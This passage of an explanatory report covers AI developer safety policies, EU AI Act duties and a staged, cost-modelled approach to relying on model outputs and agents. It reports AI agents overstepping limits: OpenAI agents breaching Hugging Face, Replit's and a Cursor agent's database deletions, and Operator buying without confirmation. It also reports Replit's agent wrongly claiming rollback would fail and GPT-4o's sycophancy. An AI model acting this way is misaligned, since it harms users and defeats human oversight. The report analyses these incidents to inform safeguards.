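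| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Anthropic, with comments from internal and some external reviewers |

The argument for Anthropic's change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The argument against it is that competition is strongest when several companies are close to a dangerous capability, which is when a pause would be most useful. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, though its levels make it easier for outsiders to see when a safeguard is required. A risk report can cover dangers that no threshold anticipated, but readers have to trust the company's judgement of the evidence as a whole.

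The report on Mythos Preview shows the strength and the weakness of that approach. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the danger from harmful actions by the model itself to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It admitted errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that the same standard would be insufficient for more capable models. But a risk report can't include failures that the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic published this one on 7 April, and the earliest of the three incidents dates from that month, in a test that the company wrongly believed was offline.

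### Legal duties in the European Union

Both companies can change their own rules, but not the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has imposed duties on developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU. Developers must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This last duty is probably the most useful one for deployers.

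Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties because these models could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

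Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. A similar rule in Australia might have led OpenAI to give notice sooner, but it would not have helped anyone at OpenAI discover the breach earlier.

It is also unclear whether the law covers the most serious of the 2026 incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator could argue that a test that affects outside companies goes beyond research, but a developer could dispute that.

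### What caution costs

While a developer holds back a model, people go without its benefits. Mythos Preview can find flaws in software so that the owners can repair them, but most owners can't use it for this while access is restricted. Because it is a general-purpose model, a restriction meant to prevent hacking also denies it to people who would have used it for medicine or accounting, unless the developer can block the dangerous uses separately.

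Safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Gioino cites an earlier Fortune report that guardrails on American models obstructed Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents, and that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model instead. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

Selective access favours organisations the developer already knows. IAPS describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies, although Anthropic also included maintainers of open-source software and later added many more participants. A small hospital benefits when its software supplier repairs a flaw, but it can't use the model to examine programs it wrote itself. Although nobody elected it to do so, the developer also decides which companies get an advantage over their competitors.

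Developers largely judge their own models, and they may understate a danger to avoid delaying a product or overstate it to make the product look impressive. SingerLewak points out that outsiders could test only part of Anthropic's strongest claims about Mythos Preview, because many of the security flaws involved were still secret. The secrecy was reasonable, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, but it left readers to take much of the evidence on trust.

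Outside investigators can help only with what they are able to examine. METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation that studies how to control AI systems, wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Their remit therefore excluded the early signs from May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warnings.

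Chan argues that we can't fully trust developers to report on the safety of their own models, partly because developers often run these models internally without the safeguards that customers see. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing details, and Anthropic reported intrusions that the victims it reached had not detected. But Anthropic found those intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. A developer that has reported no such incidents may therefore not have looked for them.

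## How should reliance be widened, and when should it be withdrawn?

A deployer can't wait until developers have discovered everything a model can do, but it can start with uses where mistakes do little harm and give the model more to do as evidence builds up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not increase just because its capability does. For example, a firm can install a much better model and still check every output until it has its own evidence that this is no longer necessary.

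### Four stages of reliance

In the first stage, the model runs alongside the existing work and nobody relies on its output. Employees at the contract firm would keep finding termination dates by hand while the model processes the same contracts. The firm can check the model's dates against theirs, so the only extra costs are the model itself and a lawyer's time to settle disagreements. This check is imperfect because employees get 1% of dates wrong and will sometimes make the same mistake as the model.

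The model doesn't have to be very accurate before the firm starts using it with a check on every output. A date found by hand costs $14, including expected losses from errors. A model's date costs $5 to check, plus $12 to redo it if the checker catches an error, or $200 if the checker misses one. With checkers who catch 90% of errors, the average cost is:

5 + (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 200) × p = 5 + 30.8p

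This is below $14 whenever the model's error rate, p, is below about 29%, and checking a few dozen contracts is usually enough to tell whether p is that low. The firm should also plant some errors to confirm that checkers catch 90% of them, because a model with a 20% error rate is useful only if the checkers catch its errors reliably.

The firm needs stronger evidence to move from full checks to a sample. For its break-even rate of 2.8%, it needs about 107 contracts without an error. During the sampling stage, most dates go straight into the database, but a person still decides what to do about each contract. In the last stage, an agent itself acts on the dates, for instance by sending termination notices to suppliers.

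A wrong notice probably costs more than a wrong database entry. If it costs $2,000, the firm needs about 1,080 clean contracts, which would take almost 11 months to collect from a sample of 100 a month. Going back to checking every contract would supply them in about 16 days.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model alongside existing work | Good results on a few past cases | Enough comparisons to estimate the error rate |
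| Check every output | An error rate below about 29%, and checkers who catch planted errors | A clean run of about 107 contracts, or checkers who start to miss planted errors |
| Check a sample | The clean run, on contracts chosen at random | Four errors in a month's sample, a new model version or a new kind of contract |
| Let an agent act unattended within limits | A longer clean run, plus tests that the limits block forbidden actions and that staff can undo permitted ones | Any action outside the limits, even a harmless one |

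If a sample contains too many errors, the firm should usually move the model back one stage. If an agent acts outside its limits, the firm should stop it immediately, because even one such action is evidence that the limits don't work. Either response requires people who can still do the work. If the firm has dismissed everyone who used to find or check dates, it will have to keep using outputs it no longer trusts.

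### What a monthly sample can detect

Suppose the firm checks 100 randomly chosen dates a month, at a cost of $500, and goes back to full checks if it finds four or more errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of an alarm in any month is:

1 − Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3

At an error rate of 1%, the firm gets a false alarm in about 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm is about 74% in any one month and 93% within two months. The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one.

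| True error rate | Alarm at three errors | Alarm at four errors | Alarm at five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 58% | 35% | 18% |
| 5% | 88% | 74% | 56% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. A false alarm leads to a month of full checks, which wastes about $6,400 if the true error rate is 1%. Missing a rise to 5% costs about $8,000 a month more than full checks would. On average, lowering the threshold from four errors to three costs an extra $390 in a good month (1%) and saves about $1,120 in a bad one (5%). The change saves money overall only if more than about a quarter of months are bad.

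A rise from 1% to 3% is much harder to detect and takes almost three months on average to notice, but each month of delay costs only about $800 because 3% is close to the break-even rate. Errors that the checkers miss matter more. If they catch 90% of the errors in the sample, the chance of noticing a rise to 5% within a month drops from 74% to 66%.

After an alarm, the firm also has to decide whether to check the 1,900 dates it accepted unchecked that month. At an error rate of 5%, about 95 of them are wrong. Checking them all would cost $9,500 and prevent about $17,100 in losses, if nobody has acted on them yet.

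Random samples are poor at catching errors confined to one source. If a new supplier sends 40 contracts a month and the model gets all of them wrong, the overall error rate rises by only 2 percentage points. The firm would do better to check every contract from a new supplier until it has seen enough of them. Samples are also nearly useless when errors are very expensive. If a wrong date costs $20,000, an error rate of 0.1% is more than three times the break-even rate, but a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including an error, so the firm should keep checking everything.

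### Two deleted databases

An agent can do a lot of damage between monthly samples. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

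Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases, where programmers try things out, from production databases, which hold live data. It also improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases protects live data even when the model ignores an instruction, which the freeze could not do because it depended on the model following one.

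A similar accident happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup’s database* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, and used it to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a command that deleted the production database.

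Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* says that the newest restore point was months old and that customers had to reconstruct bookings by hand. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the company has since recovered all the data. He says Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The press reports may predate the recovery, but for a while PocketOS had to run its business without the data.

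Both agents later wrote explanations that many news reports treated as confessions. Such explanations are also model outputs and can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, yet he recovered the data himself. A firm that needs to know what an agent did should check the systems the agent used.

### Limits that don't depend on a forecast

An agent running Opus 4.6 at PocketOS looked for a token and used it to delete a database. It could not have done so if it had only had access to the test environment, and nobody would have had to predict its behavior to set that limit.

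The most basic limit is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, PocketOS had created the token just to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, the agent could read a credential that had nothing to do with its task. The contract firm could let its agent read one folder and fill in one column of the database, and keep all other credentials off the machine the agent runs on.

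The second limit is to make actions reversible. Railway's website already let users cancel a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that those deletions could now be reversed for 48 hours too. Backups need the same protection, since a backup is of little use if the command that deletes the original data can also delete the backup.

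A delay works best for mistakes that people notice quickly. A company soon finds out that its database is missing, but a wrong termination notice waiting in a queue looks just like a correct one, so a 48-hour hold helps only if somebody reads the notices. Some actions, such as sending a password to an outside server, cannot be undone, so an agent should not have access to the password in the first place.

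The firm can require a person's approval for high-stakes actions that staff can't undo, but software outside the model has to enforce that requirement. Crane told his followers that system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing" (The Indian Express, *‘No warning, no confirmation’*). Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

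Approval requests should also be rare enough that people read them. In a 2026 study described below, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. If the contract firm's agent took 10,000 actions a month and the same share were irreversible, approving those 80 at $5 each would cost $400. Approving all 10,000 would cost $50,000, and the reviewers would probably soon stop reading the requests carefully.

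Logs let a firm find out what happened and which outputs to recheck, though they don't prevent failures. After Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, internal documents referred to a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one incident involved AI and none involved AI-written code. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, and Amazon's engineers could do so only from records of who or what made each change and on what advice.

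Any of these limits can fail. OpenAI believed its test environment was sealed, but its agents still reached Hugging Face. A model that is good at finding flaws may find one in the software that confines it. Using several limits together reduces the danger, because an agent that gets past one still faces the others. At PocketOS, a narrower token or a delay on deletions would have been enough.

### How people widen reliance in practice

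Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of customer interactions with agents, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

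Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The evidence fits that account, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People whose early sessions went badly may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

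The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true on average, but Anthropic sells the product, and how long users leave an agent alone doesn't show that its work was good.

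In its wider data, which covers other companies' agents, Anthropic found less supervision on harder tasks, with people involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and tended to label them as involving people when they didn't.

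*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to what it had done after about 46% of their prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. Yet code written entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code by people alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that users can object often and still miss serious errors.

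Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61% of this group also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking at it closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

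| Practice | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
| Rely on automated tests when reviewing code | 38% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2.1%. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like trust with poor specificity, since people seem to apply a general level of trust to most tasks. However, 70% of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from developers differing in which kinds of work they trust agents with.

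Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions less carefully. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also less careful, with 70% often approving some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and grow tired of approvals.

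The survey data is self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the results still give firms a good reason not to leave the stages of reliance to each employee's judgement. In more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy, respondents asked for agents that are limited, observable or reversible, and an employer can provide much of that without waiting for a better model.

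### Changes between versions

When the model is replaced by a new version, the firm can't rely on the old version's error rate, but much of what it has learned still applies. The loss from a wrong date and the time a check takes stay the same, as do the permissions and backups, which don't depend on the model. The checkers' measured catch rate is only partly reliable, because the new version may make kinds of errors they haven't seen.

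Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

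Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the tests had measured changes in behaviour, not ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that couldn't tell primes from composites would score almost 100% if it called every number prime and almost zero if it called every number composite. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which the coding test counted as errors.

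Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. With composite numbers included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so part of the decline remained. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs ran, more than in March. The critics were right that GPT-4 had not become worse at programming, but a firm's software would still have failed if it passed the model's code straight to another program.

A developer can miss such changes too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The contract firm's tests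 would probably have missed the change, because flattery is unlikely to affect how a model reports a termination date. The risk would have been greater for a firm that used the model to criticise employees' drafts.

Outputs can also get worse when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its models in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. Firms should therefore keep sampling outputs even if nobody has announced an update.

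A model's name can also cover several versions. The first checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview that the UK's AI Security Institute tested finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later one finished it in 6 of 10. Ten runs each is too few to be sure that the later version was better. If both were equally capable, the later one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed the second simulated network, which the first had not, so the improvement was probably real. A firm that had set an agent's permissions based on the first result would have been relying on an outdated test, even though the model's name had not changed.

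### Managing an update

Many developers let business customers choose a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, so that customers control when they change versions. People who use a chatbot through a website often don't have this option. A fixed version doesn't protect against faults in the provider's systems, like those at Anthropic.

Before switching to a new version, a firm can run a regression test, which repeats old cases to see whether anything that used to work now fails. Suppose the contract firm has 2,000 past contracts with known dates, of which the old version got 20 wrong. The new version gives a different answer on 40. A lawyer finds that these changes correct 12 old errors, introduce 26 new ones, and replace two wrong dates with other wrong dates. The new version therefore makes 20 − 12 + 26 = 34 errors, a rate of 1.7%. That is still below break-even, but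 the firm should find out whether the 26 new errors have something in common, such as a supplier whose contracts nobody checks any more.

Comparing versions is cheap because people have to read only the contracts on which the versions disagree. At $5 each, the 40 checks cost $200. From them the firm can tell that the new version makes 14 more errors than the old one, even without knowing the correct dates for the other contracts, but it can't tell how many errors the two versions share. The firm should regularly add recent contracts to the test, since old ones gradually stop resembling its current work.

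The next step is a gradual rollout, in which the new version handles a small part of the work while the old one does the rest. The firm could give the new version 100 contracts a month and check them all. If it gets 10% of dates wrong, it will make about 10 errors, and checkers will catch most of them. If the firm instead moved all its contracts at once and checked only a sample, about 200 wrong dates would reach the database before the first alarm.

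The firm will eventually have to switch models, even if it isn't ready, because developers retire old ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Business customers usually get more warning. Anthropic, for example, has promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models.

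Sixty days is plenty for a firm whose errors cost $200, but a firm whose errors cost $20,000 needs a five-month test. The second firm will have to go back to checking every output when the old version disappears, and it should include that cost when deciding whether to use the model at all.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The law will soon require parts of this for some uses. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The contract firm's date extraction is probably not high-risk, but a system that ranks the firm's job applicants would be.

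These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also says they should remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice despite their AI training.

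Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do:

- follow the provider's instructions for use, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities
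- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them

Deployers that breach these rules can be fined as much as developers of general-purpose models. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, also takes on the provider's duties.

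The Act doesn't specify how many outputs a deployer must check or how many errors should trigger a suspension. Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has an obvious commercial interest in this position, but developers reported careless approvals to Wu and colleagues, which supports the argument. Article 26 leaves room for a deployer to use samples and alarms instead, as long as somebody has the authority to stop the system and the training to know when to do so.
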